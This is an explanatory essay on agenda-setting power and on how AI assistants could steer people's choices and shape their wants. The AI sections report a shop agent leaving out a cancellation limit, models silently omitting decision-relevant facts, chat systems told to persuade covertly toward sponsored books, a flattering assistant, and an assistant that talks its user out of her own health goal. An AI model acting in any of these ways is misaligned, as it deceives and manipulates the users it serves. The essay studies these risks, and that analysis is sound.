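Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast appeared to have found a remedy in 1984. They showed that if voters look ahead and the setter must stick to a fixed list of proposals, she can get only policies that the default does not "cover". The default covers a policy if the default beats it and so does every policy that beats the default. In the example, *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and so does *y*, the only policy that beats *z*. A setter with a fixed list therefore cannot reach *w*. The best she can do is *x*, by proposing *x* first and *y* second. The voters accept *x* because they see that refusing it would leave them with *y*.

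Ali and colleagues found that this protection comes from the fixed list, and that foresight no longer protects voters once the setter can respond to each vote. The result also holds under several other procedures, including one in which the first proposal to pass ends the debate. In each round, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that would beat the current default. This plan works both on voters who look no further than the next vote and on voters who foresee everything. Whether it works on a group that mixes the two is an open question.

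### Limits on the setter

If the only issue is how much to spend, the preferences are not manipulable unless the setter wants exactly what the median voter wants. In the budget example, once spending reaches 80, the official wants more and a majority wants less, so no further change can please both and extra rounds would gain the official nothing. With two dimensions, the setter also can't get the policy she wants if it lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. With three or more dimensions, the preferences are almost always manipulable, at least in the standard model, where people judge policies by their distance from an ideal.

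An agenda setter can therefore gain by bundling issues. Suppose a council chair cannot get the school budget she wants when councillors vote on it separately. She can combine it with roads and parks, even if she is already content with both, and use concessions on one issue to win votes on another. After the last vote, she can have the school budget she wanted, with roads and parks back as they were.

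The setter can get her way even more easily when the proposals divide money. Suppose that three voters have $30 each, the setter has nothing, and a voter who neither gains nor loses votes yes. The setter first proposes to take voter 3's money, and voters 1 and 2 approve because they lose nothing. She then proposes to take voter 2's money, and voters 1 and 3 approve for the same reason. Finally, she takes voter 1's money with the votes of voters 2 and 3. Ali and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, three rounds are enough for the setter to take everything under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority, even if the voters foresee what she will do. The proof assumes that each voter settles the same tie the same way every time, and it doesn't apply if any single voter has a veto.

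The setter can also lose power when one option beats all the others. Ali and colleagues change the voters' preferences in the four-policy example so that there is no policy that both the setter and a majority prefer to *x*. Starting from *z*, she now gets *x* however many rounds there are. She would get *w* if she could commit to proposing *w* first and *y* second, because the voters would accept *w* to avoid *y*. But they know that if they refused *w*, she would propose *x* instead of *y*, because she prefers it, so they wait for *x*. Even so, a group does not always choose the option that beats all the others. In the budget example, 50 beats every other option, but the official still gets 80.

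A setter can also have too few rounds to get what she wants. From *z* she gets only *y* with one round and *x* with two, and she may need more rounds as the number of policies grows. The theorem guarantees that some number of rounds is enough, but that may be more than any real meeting allows. Feld, Grofman and Miller studied McKelvey's result geometrically and found it much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' preferences than away from it. In the model of Ali and colleagues, a setter can eventually pull like-minded voters to a policy far from anything they want, but this could take a very long time because there is little disagreement to exploit at each step.

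The setter does worse with no deadline than with a near one. Other economists have studied talks with no time limit, which end only when the setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote. Applied to the four policies, their analysis implies that the setter will stop if the group reaches *w*. If the group reaches *x*, she will propose *w* and a majority will accept it. A group at *y* therefore knows that accepting *x* means ending up with *w*. Since a majority prefers *y* to *w*, the group rejects *x*. A setter who starts from *z* can get no further than *y*.

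A deadline helps the agenda setter because it makes her promise to stick to an offer believable. If she offers *x* in the last round, nobody needs to fear that she will change it afterwards. Without a last round, she could always make another offer. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter does best with several rounds and a known end, and that she may gain by inventing a deadline if there is none. For example, she could declare a crisis or attach her proposal to something with a real deadline, such as an increase in the government's borrowing limit.

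The order of votes could also protect the group. If the rules required a last vote between the finished proposal and the original *z*, *w* would lose unanimously and *x* would lose by two to one, so *y* would be the best the setter could get. The vote would have to be final, because if she could bring a new bill the next day with that result as the default, the sequence could begin again.

### What committees do in practice

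The best-known attempt to do this with real people began in a large flying club that was about to decide how many aircraft to have and of what kinds. Two of its members, Levine and Plott, had preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. Their paper *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) examines how the way a group narrows down many options can affect its choice. As they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

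In a club this divided, the order of the questions could plausibly affect the answer. But a single meeting cannot show what the same people would have bought under a different agenda, and members may also have changed their minds as they talked.

Laboratory committees allow a better test because the experimenter can pay members according to which option wins, and so knows what each of them wants. Plott and Levine concluded from their experiments that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not know the limits of that range or exactly why the method worked. The early experiments also severely restricted what members could say to each other, and several theories predicted that the agenda would matter less if people could talk.

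*Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) reports an experiment designed to encourage discussion. The agenda was still a predominant factor in the result. This is evidence that discussion alone does not free a group from a setter's control, although members of a laboratory group have little time to organize and will probably never meet again.

Ali and colleagues point to research outside the laboratory showing that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with authority over procedure. Those findings fit the theory, but chairs also have staff, seniority and party connections, any of which might explain some of their influence.

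A chair who can choose only the order of the votes, not the proposals, has fewer ways to influence the outcome. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) designed a game in which the order should not matter to selfish players. Three people vote on three proposals, one after another, and any number can pass. Each proposal gives one member six points and takes two points from each of the others. Two players therefore lose from every proposal, so purely selfish players would vote them all down.

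Instead, many players voted for other people's proposals, hoping the proposers would return the favour, so it helped to come early, while others still had something to ask for. When a chair chose the order and everyone could see who had voted for what, members who stood to lose points from the first proposal still supported it 75 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the third. With secret ballots, the figures were 45 and 20 per cent.

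Chairs, who in this game also had a vote and a proposal of their own, put their own proposal first 61 per cent of the time, and did so more often as they gained experience. The other members' support depended on where the chair had placed their proposals. When votes were public, members whose proposals came second supported a chair's opening proposal 87 per cent of the time. Members whose proposals came last supported it less often, especially in secret votes, where they voted for the first proposal 19 per cent of the time if it was the chair's and 48 per cent of the time if it was another ordinary member's.

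This punishment was too weak to deter the chairs. The chairs also softened it by returning favours more often than other members did in secret ballots. After getting their own proposal through, they supported the last proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary members in the same position. Fischbacher and Schudy note that a chair had to choose some order and was given the job at random, so the players may not have thought the manipulation very unfair. A chair who overturned an established order, or who got the job by dubious means, might face more resistance.

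### An AI system that drafts proposals

The formal results don't depend on the setter having a vote, so they can apply to an AI system that drafts a group's proposals. Suppose the factory town's council asks a system to write a clean-air plan, and councillors only accept or reject each draft. The system then has the setter's role. If the system or its owner consistently prefers certain outcomes, the system could follow the same simple strategy as the setter in the four-policy example, which doesn't require deceiving anyone.

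The agenda setter would need to know what the councillors want, because the sequence in the example depends on a few individual preferences. If voter 1 secretly preferred *x* to *w*, the last vote would fail and short-sighted voters would stop at *x*. An AI system that had read years of the councillors' speeches and letters might guess their rankings better than a human clerk could. It could also prepare a new draft within seconds of each vote, but the councillors would still have to read and vote on it, and their patience would limit the number of rounds.

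The monopoly on proposals is the assumption least likely to hold. A councillor who dislikes the drafts can write an amendment or ask another AI system for one. In the budget example, free competition among proposals brought spending down from 80 to 50. The danger is greater where the rules allow only one source of drafts, or the drafts are so long and technical that nobody tries to write an alternative. Councillors who are unsure what a draft would do are also closer to the situation Lupia studied, in which a setter may need only one vote.

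The experiments on trading favours are a poorer guide to AI drafting systems. A human chair has a proposal of her own, so other members can reward or punish her by supporting or opposing it, and she can return the favour. A drafting system usually has neither a vote to trade nor a project that members can threaten. Members might punish the company or official behind the system if they knew who that was, but they might also assume that the order of the drafts is a technical matter and not think of punishing anybody.

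A drafting system is also likely to explain what happens if the council says no. People in a real meeting often rely on such a summary, whereas the theory assumes that the law fixes the default and everyone knows it. If the median voter in the budget example believed that rejection meant spending nothing, when it actually meant spending 20, the most that voter would accept would rise from 80 to 100.

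## AI systems that choose and order the options people see

Someone who asks an AI assistant which pension fund to choose usually decides alone, from a short list the assistant has put together, whereas a council voting on an AI system's drafts can argue about them first. Whoever controls the assistant may influence the person's choice without forbidding anything, because few people go on to look at every fund.

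In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes three ways to exercise power over people: acting directly on their interests (whatever makes their lives go better or worse), changing their options, and changing their beliefs and desires. In Lazar's example, Alice wants corporate secrets from Bob, who works for a competing firm. If she breaks his arm, she acts on his interests. If she threatens to break it unless he talks, she changes his options, because he can no longer keep quiet safely. If she gives him evidence that society would benefit from the disclosure, she changes what he believes and wants.

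AI systems can serve all three purposes. A program that helps officials allocate housing affects applicants' interests directly. Copyright software that blocks the copying of a purchased film limits the buyer's options, and a search engine affects beliefs through the sources it shows. Lazar's power over options overlaps with Lukes's second dimension of power, but the two schemes treat threats differently. Lukes counts threats among the ways to prevail in open conflict.

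Lazar judges someone's power by how strongly they can affect each person, how much of that person's life they can affect and how many people they can reach. Tiny effects on many people can add up, so someone who could shift every voter by a fraction of a per cent might decide an election in an evenly divided electorate.

### Five ways to change an option set

Suppose a resident of the factory town asks an AI assistant what to do about the soot on her windowsills. The assistant can affect her choice by removing an option, creating one, leaving one unmentioned, ranking the options or setting a default.

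If it refuses to help her write a legal claim against the factory, it removes its help with the claim from her options. Lazar uses the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management" for controlling behaviour by making some actions impossible instead of punishing them. For example, some image generators refuse to draw celebrities. A refusal is easy to notice because the user has asked for something and not got it. People are less likely to notice that an option is gone if it disappeared before they tried to use it.

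The assistant could also create an option by offering to put her in touch with neighbours who have asked about soot. Social networks similarly suggest people to befriend. She would see the offer but not know why she got this one or whether other residents got it too.

An omitted option is much harder to notice. The assistant might recommend an air purifier and better window seals but not mention the health department's complaints line. She could still call the line, but the answer looks complete, so she would need another source to find out what it left out.

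*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated shop, where another AI model played the customer. The customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. In one run, the shop's AI agent explained that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. In another run, the researchers made the agent reason privately before each step. This time the agent did not mention the limit when it asked the customer to confirm the cancellation, and the customer confirmed.

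Stored preferences can have a similar effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five AI models with a remembered profile of the user and found that they silently left out facts important to a decision at rates from 7 to 49 per cent, depending on the model. Some of these omissions may be accidental. But preferences that a web page had planted in the assistant's memory also changed what users learned, so an outsider could cause omissions deliberately.

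Ranking leaves every option in view. If the assistant puts the purifier first and the complaints line last, the resident can see the order, but not how it would differ if the assistant's maker had different aims. The theorems on voting order don't apply because she is one person choosing from a single list. Ranking affects her only if she gives more attention or trust to what comes first.

A default takes effect if the user does nothing. For example, an assistant might buy a user a purifier and order new filters every three months unless she cancels. She could notice the orders if she reads her bank statement. An assistant's own preferences also work as a default when its user gives it few instructions. Someone who asks for "a good watch" and lets the assistant pay will get whichever watch the assistant favours.

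### What AI models buy

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested those preferences in a mock online shop. The researchers told AI models to buy something for a typical person with no stated requirements. The models saw eight products in two rows of four. Across eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

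The models sometimes favoured very different products. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some stapler brands never sold.

To separate the effects of position, labels and price, the researchers gave each product *j* a score *U*<sub>j</sub>, which adds up the contributions of all its features. The chance that a model buys the product is then

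P(*j*) = exp(*U*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*U*<sub>k</sub>)

where the sum covers all eight products. Adding *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by e<sup>b</sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24 per cent. The same label raised a 10 per cent chance to 20 per cent with GPT-4.1 and to 43 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 per cent in all three.

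The models' choices also depended on a product's position. Based on the fitted scores, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick one of eight identical products 4.5 per cent of the time if it were in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 picked products in the left-hand column more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick those on the right. Telling the models to ignore position did not reduce the effect much.

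These models date from 2025, and their quirks may not have lasted. During the research, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. A routine update could therefore redirect a great many sales even if sellers and customers changed nothing. Sellers can also exploit a model's preferences. When the researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer, sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 23.6 percentage points.

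In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, question them, receive offers and pay. Depending on the model and the market, customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Such a market would reward a business for answering quickly, even if a slower competitor had a better offer.

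The order of the search results, however, made little difference to the leading models. Allouah and colleagues did find position effects, but in a different task. The models they tested chose directly from a page of products in a mock shop, whereas the agents in the market could question businesses before buying. In the market, the order in which offers arrived may have had the effect that page order had in the shop.

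### Whether people accept what they get

Neither experiment had a human customer, so neither shows that people would accept the models' choices. If the customer has let the agent pay, its choice takes effect unless the customer sends the goods back. If the customer still decides, the effect on the outcome depends on two things. Suppose two versions of an assistant give recommendations that differ by an amount *D*, and people carry a share *s* of that difference into their decisions. The results then differ by

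*s* × *D*

An AI assistant gives its maker control over a choice only if people follow its recommendations and those recommendations depend on what the maker wants. Even a heavily biased assistant changes nothing if everyone ignores it. The maker also has no control if the assistant would have recommended the same thing whatever the maker wanted, even if everyone obeys it.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both factors. They gave two AI models identical data on eleven pension products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended a risky portfolio, and GPT-4o recommended a more cautious one. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among the products, saw one of the two recommendations at random, and could then revise their choice. They could earn a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed.

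The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale, with the cautious recommendation at 0 and the risky one at 1. The two groups ended up about 0.37 apart, compared with the 1 expected if everyone had copied the recommendation they saw. Four in five participants revised their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect. People who saw the risky recommendation therefore took on more risk only because one model had answered instead of another. Nobody had tried to increase their risk-taking, but a company that wanted savers to take more risk could have picked GPT-4 Turbo for that reason.

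*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested deliberate steering. The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so without steering, people would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, which either just listed a sponsored book first or also had instructions to persuade people to choose it. The researchers then asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

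| How the system promoted books | People who chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

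The accuracy figures count people who noticed no favouritism as zero.

Ranking had a small effect on these readers, and hardly any of them noticed it, while persuasion had a large effect. On Dahl's measure, a company that instructed the chat to persuade would have power of about 0.61 − 0.20 = 0.41 over whether a customer chose a sponsored book. This is good evidence of control because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. If they had sponsored different books, people would have chosen differently. The labels and the warning did not reliably reduce the effect of persuasion.

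In the persuasive chats, the assistant mostly left the other books on the list but made them look worse. It described sponsored books at greater length, by about 67 words, and often added warnings to the others or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the conversation had more of these warnings and flat descriptions. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so other features of the conversations might explain part of that link. Still, an assistant may be able to steer people away from an option without hiding it, by describing it unenthusiastically.

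The stakes were low, since people were choosing a book that cost between $3 and $10. Most gave up the book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. People who had been steered were about as likely as the others to keep their books. Learning which books were sponsored lowered the share who kept theirs by only about five percentage points.

In hiring, separate experiments have tested AI models for bias and measured how biased recommendations affect people's choices. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which AI models that screened résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations, whose racial bias the researchers had set. Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the bias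 was severe, they chose the candidates the AI preferred about 90 per cent of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Together, these findings suggest that a human reviewer may be weak protection against a biased shortlist. But 90 per cent is probably a high estimate for real hiring, because it comes from the most severe bias in the experiment. The candidates were also equally qualified, so reviewers could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that, in simulations, applicants who used the evaluating model to write their résumés were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The paper covers only the model's choices, so it does not show how many of these applicants would then have got the job.

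People do not always follow advice, even when they like its source. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI model, some with an adviser and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the advisers', but neither changed how much they gave. People may have firmer views about their own generosity than about which of eleven pension products to buy.

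Outside the laboratory, the effect of a single answer seems small but measurable. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used data from people who had agreed to let a company record their browsing and conversations with AI assistants. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it, the chance that the person searched for the brand within a week rose by 4.4 percentage points, but by only 0.6 points for similar brands that the same answer left out.

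In *Straight to the Product* (2026), Iannelli and Ai tracked whether people visited product pages at twenty large online shops after an AI assistant named the products. About 2% of answers that named a product were followed by a visit to its page within a day, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. Most visitors did not click on a link from the assistant, so the shops could rarely tell that an assistant had sent them. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells measurements of such effects. Their data are observational and do not include purchases, and some people may have had the product in mind before they asked.

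### Limits set before anyone asks

The resident troubled by soot could protect herself by asking a second assistant, but only if the two differ in what they can offer. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, point out that every agent needs infrastructure to run on, data to reason from and an objective to pursue. Whoever controls these can limit what any agent offers, no matter which company built it.

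The options an assistant gives a woman who asks about smoke from a factory can be limited or biased without anyone tampering with its answer. If the town's complaints line accepts only phone calls, an assistant without a phone connection can't file her complaint. If the factory keeps its emissions data private, no assistant can tell her how bad the smoke is. If assistants earn their makers a commission on sales, they may all recommend an air purifier.

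Gamba and colleagues trace such limits through earlier programs meant to act for their users. One example is the ad blocker, a web browser extension. Google's Chrome used to let extensions inspect and cancel a page's requests as they happened. In 2019 Google announced a replacement, Manifest V3, which requires extensions to submit their rules in advance and limits how many they can have. This changed what all ad blockers could do in Chrome, although Google did not ban any of them.

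Google, which sells advertising, gave security and speed as its reasons, and developers disagree about how much worse blocking became. People could switch to Firefox, which kept the old system. From 2019, Chrome also by default filtered out ads that broke an industry coalition's standards, even for people who had never installed an ad blocker. Google had helped found the coalition, which had no formal representatives from consumer groups.

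Platforms can also quietly change what their recommendation systems optimize for. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from recommending videos mainly by how often people clicked on them to how long people watched. It may have done so because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles, because longer viewing sold more advertising, or both. The change affected which videos YouTube showed people before they asked for anything.

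Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming around the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that AI agents use to connect to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in late 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Companies that provide AI platforms sit on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board, while organizations that represent users have no formal standing.

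This is a reason to watch the protocol, but it doesn't show that the protocol has narrowed anyone's options. A common standard can also connect agents to services they couldn't otherwise reach. In the budget example, competition among proposals took away the official's advantage, but competition among assistants protects people less if all the assistants depend on the same standard and its owners decide what it allows.

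### Finding options that people would have missed

An assistant can also add to the options a person knows about. The resident may never have heard of the complaints line until an assistant mentions it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI model flattered people and framed its advice to suit their existing leanings. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together on average. One likely reason is that the model brought up considerations they had neglected, even while agreeing with them.

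In Microsoft's simulated market, customers wanted particular dishes along with features such as outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked any one of these counted as worthless. Agents based on the leading models questioned the restaurants, and so did better for their customers than a rule of buying the cheapest meal with the right dishes, which ignored the other features. When a perfect search gave the agents the three best matches, some came close to the best possible result. But when an ordinary search returned 100 results instead of three, customers did worse, with losses ranging from about 4 per cent with GPT-4o to 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

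In the shopping data, recommendations seem to have brought people into the shop without stopping them from looking at other products. People who went to look at a recommended product kept browsing, and Iannelli and Ai estimate that views of products the assistant had not named also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5.

An assistant can widen someone's options while steering the choice among them. If it tells a resident about a complaints line but not about a lawsuit her neighbours have started, she is better informed than she would have been alone. To find out whether she was steered, one would have to compare the answer with what the same assistant would have said if its maker had no stake in the matter. Salvi and colleagues could make that kind of comparison because they had chosen which books were sponsored. Participants were more satisfied with the chat than with the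 search page, but no more confident that they had picked a book that suited them.

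## Shaping what people want

The chat program that persuaded e-book readers to choose sponsored books changed one purchase at a time. If a company could change what those readers like, they would choose its books unprompted.

In 1974 Lukes asked whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give other people the desires one wants them to have. His third dimension of power requires that A influences what B believes or wants, that B therefore accepts something B would otherwise have objected to, and that A wants that thing or benefits from it. The version of the factory town where nobody complains meets all three conditions if the residents would otherwise have wanted filters.

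A does not have to intend to shape what people want. Lukes argues that a company selling a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists do not know of the danger, as long as they could have found out. Cigarette makers did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. But unintended influence may fall short of control over outcomes. If the town's schools praise the smoke out of habit, and would still do so if the managers wanted filters, the managers benefit from the residents' beliefs without controlling them.

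A parent who gets a child to like vegetables also meets the three conditions, since the child would otherwise have refused to eat the vegetables. Lukes can accept this because he no longer thinks that power must do harm. But his main subject is domination, in which people come to accept something that is bad for them. To identify domination, he needs a way to tell what is bad for them.

### Beliefs, desires and settling for less

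A resident who never complains about smoke may believe it is harmless. He still wants to be healthy, so a doctor with good evidence could persuade him to complain. His neighbour knows the smoke causes illness but has come to care more about living in a proud steel town than about her lungs. Medical evidence will not change her mind, because she already accepts it. A third resident once wanted clean air, decided the town would never have it, and stopped wanting it.

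The social theorist Jon Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants like the third resident's. His model is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, preferences adapt unconsciously, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguishes this process from learning and from the self-discipline of a Stoic or a Buddhist, who decides to want less.

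Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does it no harm, because it does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it could not have them, so its indifference is a poor reason for keeping them out of its reach.

An investigator can try to tell the three residents apart by changing their circumstances. The first should complain again when shown evidence, and the third should complain again when given a realistic chance of getting filters. If neither change has any effect, the desire itself has probably changed.

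A survey from India shows that people who are worse off may complain less. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, researchers asked widows and widowers about their health. Women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. The economist Amartya Sen, whose discussion Lukes cites, saw this as quiet acceptance of deprivation. But the widows might have felt ill and thought it unwise to say so. James Scott, who suspected hidden resistance in Gaventa's valley, argued that oppressed people often pretend to be content in front of those above them. Researchers cannot tell from survey answers alone whether people have come to expect less or are hiding their complaints.

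Elster did not think that rulers could cause this sort of resignation on purpose, because he regarded it as a by-product, a state of mind that nobody can bring about by trying to. Lukes replied in his second edition (2005) that he saw no reason why manipulation could not produce it, and that power can shape desires without anyone intending it to. Lukes seems to be right, because someone who wants people to stop wanting something only has to keep it out of their reach for long enough. An assistant that never mentions legal action against a factory limits its users' options at first. After some years, they might no longer think of a lawsuit as something they could want.

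### A teacher, an advertiser, a censor and a flatterer

A geometry teacher changes what pupils believe by giving them proofs they can check. Lukes could not decide whether this kind of persuasion is power. The teacher causes the pupils to form a new belief, but they accept it because of the reasons, which would have convinced them coming from anyone. The proof also doesn't remove any objection the pupils had. A history teacher in the factory town who praises the steelworks and leaves out the medical records comes much closer to the third dimension of power if the pupils grow up without complaining.

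Advertising shapes preferences, but it often fails the second condition. Someone who buys an air purifier after seeing an advertisement would otherwise have gone without one, so the advertisement prevented no objection. But suppose the factory pays for advertisements that present soot as a household problem that each family solves by buying a purifier. If residents then stop thinking of filters for the factory, the advertisements have prevented an objection.

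A censor who bans a report linking smoke to lung disease may exercise two dimensions of power. If someone knows about the report but is afraid to mention it, the censor has suppressed her grievance, which is the second dimension. The censor exercises the third dimension over someone who never learns that the smoke is making him ill and so never forms a grievance.

Suppose a man shows an AI assistant his plan for a restaurant, and the assistant calls it brilliant. He believes the assistant and stops showing the plan to friends who might criticize it. If this happens often enough, he may come to prefer advice that pleases him. He would once have objected to paying for a poor adviser, but now he renews his subscription, which benefits the company that sells it. This can satisfy Lukes's three conditions even if nobody at the company planned it.

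### What people would otherwise have wanted

Anyone who claims that power produced a person's want has to say what that person would have wanted otherwise. In 1974 Lukes compared three views of people's interests. Liberals equate interests with what people actually want, and reformists add wants that the political system hides. Radicals, including Lukes, hold that the system may have produced the wants themselves, so they define interests by what people would want if they were able to choose.

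Appeals to people's "real interests" could give a tyrant an excuse to ignore what they say. Lukes therefore insisted that the people subject to power, not those who hold it, must identify their own real interests, by "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy" and, in particular, independently of that power. Democratic participation might be one such condition.

That made real interests a matter for evidence. Lukes suggested watching what people do when power over them weakens, as it did for the Czechs in 1968, or when they see a way out. In India, Untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality, although outsiders often thought that the lowest castes accepted their rank. Many became Buddhists together in 1956, led by B. R. Ambedkar. Other evidence is less clear. Some low castes rose by adopting the customs of the Brahmins,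 the highest caste, which suggests that they disliked their own position but perhaps not the ranking itself. Lukes granted that evidence of this kind is never conclusive.

Critics replied that an observer still has to choose the conditions under which B's choice would count. Benton asked in 1981 how anyone would know that enough of A's power was gone, or that some third party had not taken A's place. If B had grown up under completely different institutions, it is not clear that the person choosing would still be B. Bradshaw had objected in 1976 that removing one influence after another leads to a world without society, in which nobody has ever formed a preference.

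In 2005 Lukes gave a looser answer, that what counts as a real interest depends on what an investigator is trying to explain and by what method. The investigator has to justify both, and no single list of interests settles every case. A researcher who explains politics by material interests will look at income and health. One who studies how people choose under constraints can ask what they would choose from a wider set of options. On this second approach, steelworkers in Gary who put up with smoke to keep their jobs have chosen sensibly from what is available, but their real interest is in having both clean air and work. Lukes suggests that nationwide pollution controls could have given them both, because no town would then have been at a disadvantage.

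This is a good reply to Baldwin's point that people may knowingly accept smoke for the sake of jobs. Its drawback is that two careful researchers with different frameworks can study the same contented town and disagree about whether any power is operating there.

In 1997, Colin Hay accused Lukes of paternalism, arguing that he portrayed ordinary people as dupes whose true interests only a detached academic could see. Lukes answered that "false consciousness", the Marxist term for people's failure to see their own interests, need only refer to the effects of a power to mislead. Censorship and disinformation mislead people, and so does presenting an arrangement as natural when it could be different. He added that such power is never complete. People can see that a standard is unfair and still live by it, as many women do when they diet or have cosmetic surgery because their income and happiness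 may depend on how they look.

The answer works well for false beliefs, because an observer can check whether smoke causes lung disease without deciding how anyone ought to live. It is much weaker for changed desires. Lukes himself mentions Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it would damn them. Survival and obedience to God both matter to them, and no fact about the treatment shows which is the real interest.

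More data about people will not remove the problem either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to work out both what they want and how rational they are. A man who eats cake every day may love cake, or he may want to stop but lack the willpower. To choose between these explanations, an observer must assume something about what a reasonable person would do.

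### Judging how the change came about

One can instead ask whether the process that changed the person was acceptable. Franklin and colleagues point to two kinds of preference that help answer this question. People have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone has a racist impulse and wishes to be rid of it. They also have preferences about how their preferences form. A woman may be happy to acquire a taste for opera by going to performances but not through hypnosis, even if she would enjoy opera equally either way.

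Three tests follow from this. The influence should be open, meaning the person can find out that it is happening and how it works. The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that hidden influence violates autonomy because it leaves people unable to explain correctly where their preferences came from. The influence should also be resistible, so that the person can consider it and refuse with little effort or penalty. Finally, the person should endorse the change afterwards.

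The geometry teacher passes all three tests. A censor fails the first, at least with people who do not know that anything is missing and therefore cannot resist. Advertisers are usually open about wanting to sell something, but less open about their techniques. The flattering assistant may fail the test of openness, because the man with the restaurant plan mistakes its praise for an honest assessment.

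Endorsement afterwards is the least reliable test, because the same influence that changes a want can produce the endorsement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly content, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Telling her exactly what the assistant did, then asking whether she still endorses the change, would make the test stricter, but she would still be answering as someone the assistant had reassured.

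These tests still require value judgments. Many philosophers would ask what Alice would want if she were calm, fully informed and free from pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people think their truest preferences emerge at emotional moments, so even this standard depends on what kind of person someone wants to be. But an investigator can often find out whether a company disclosed what it was doing and how hard it was to refuse, which is easier than working out what a whole town would have wanted if its history had been different.

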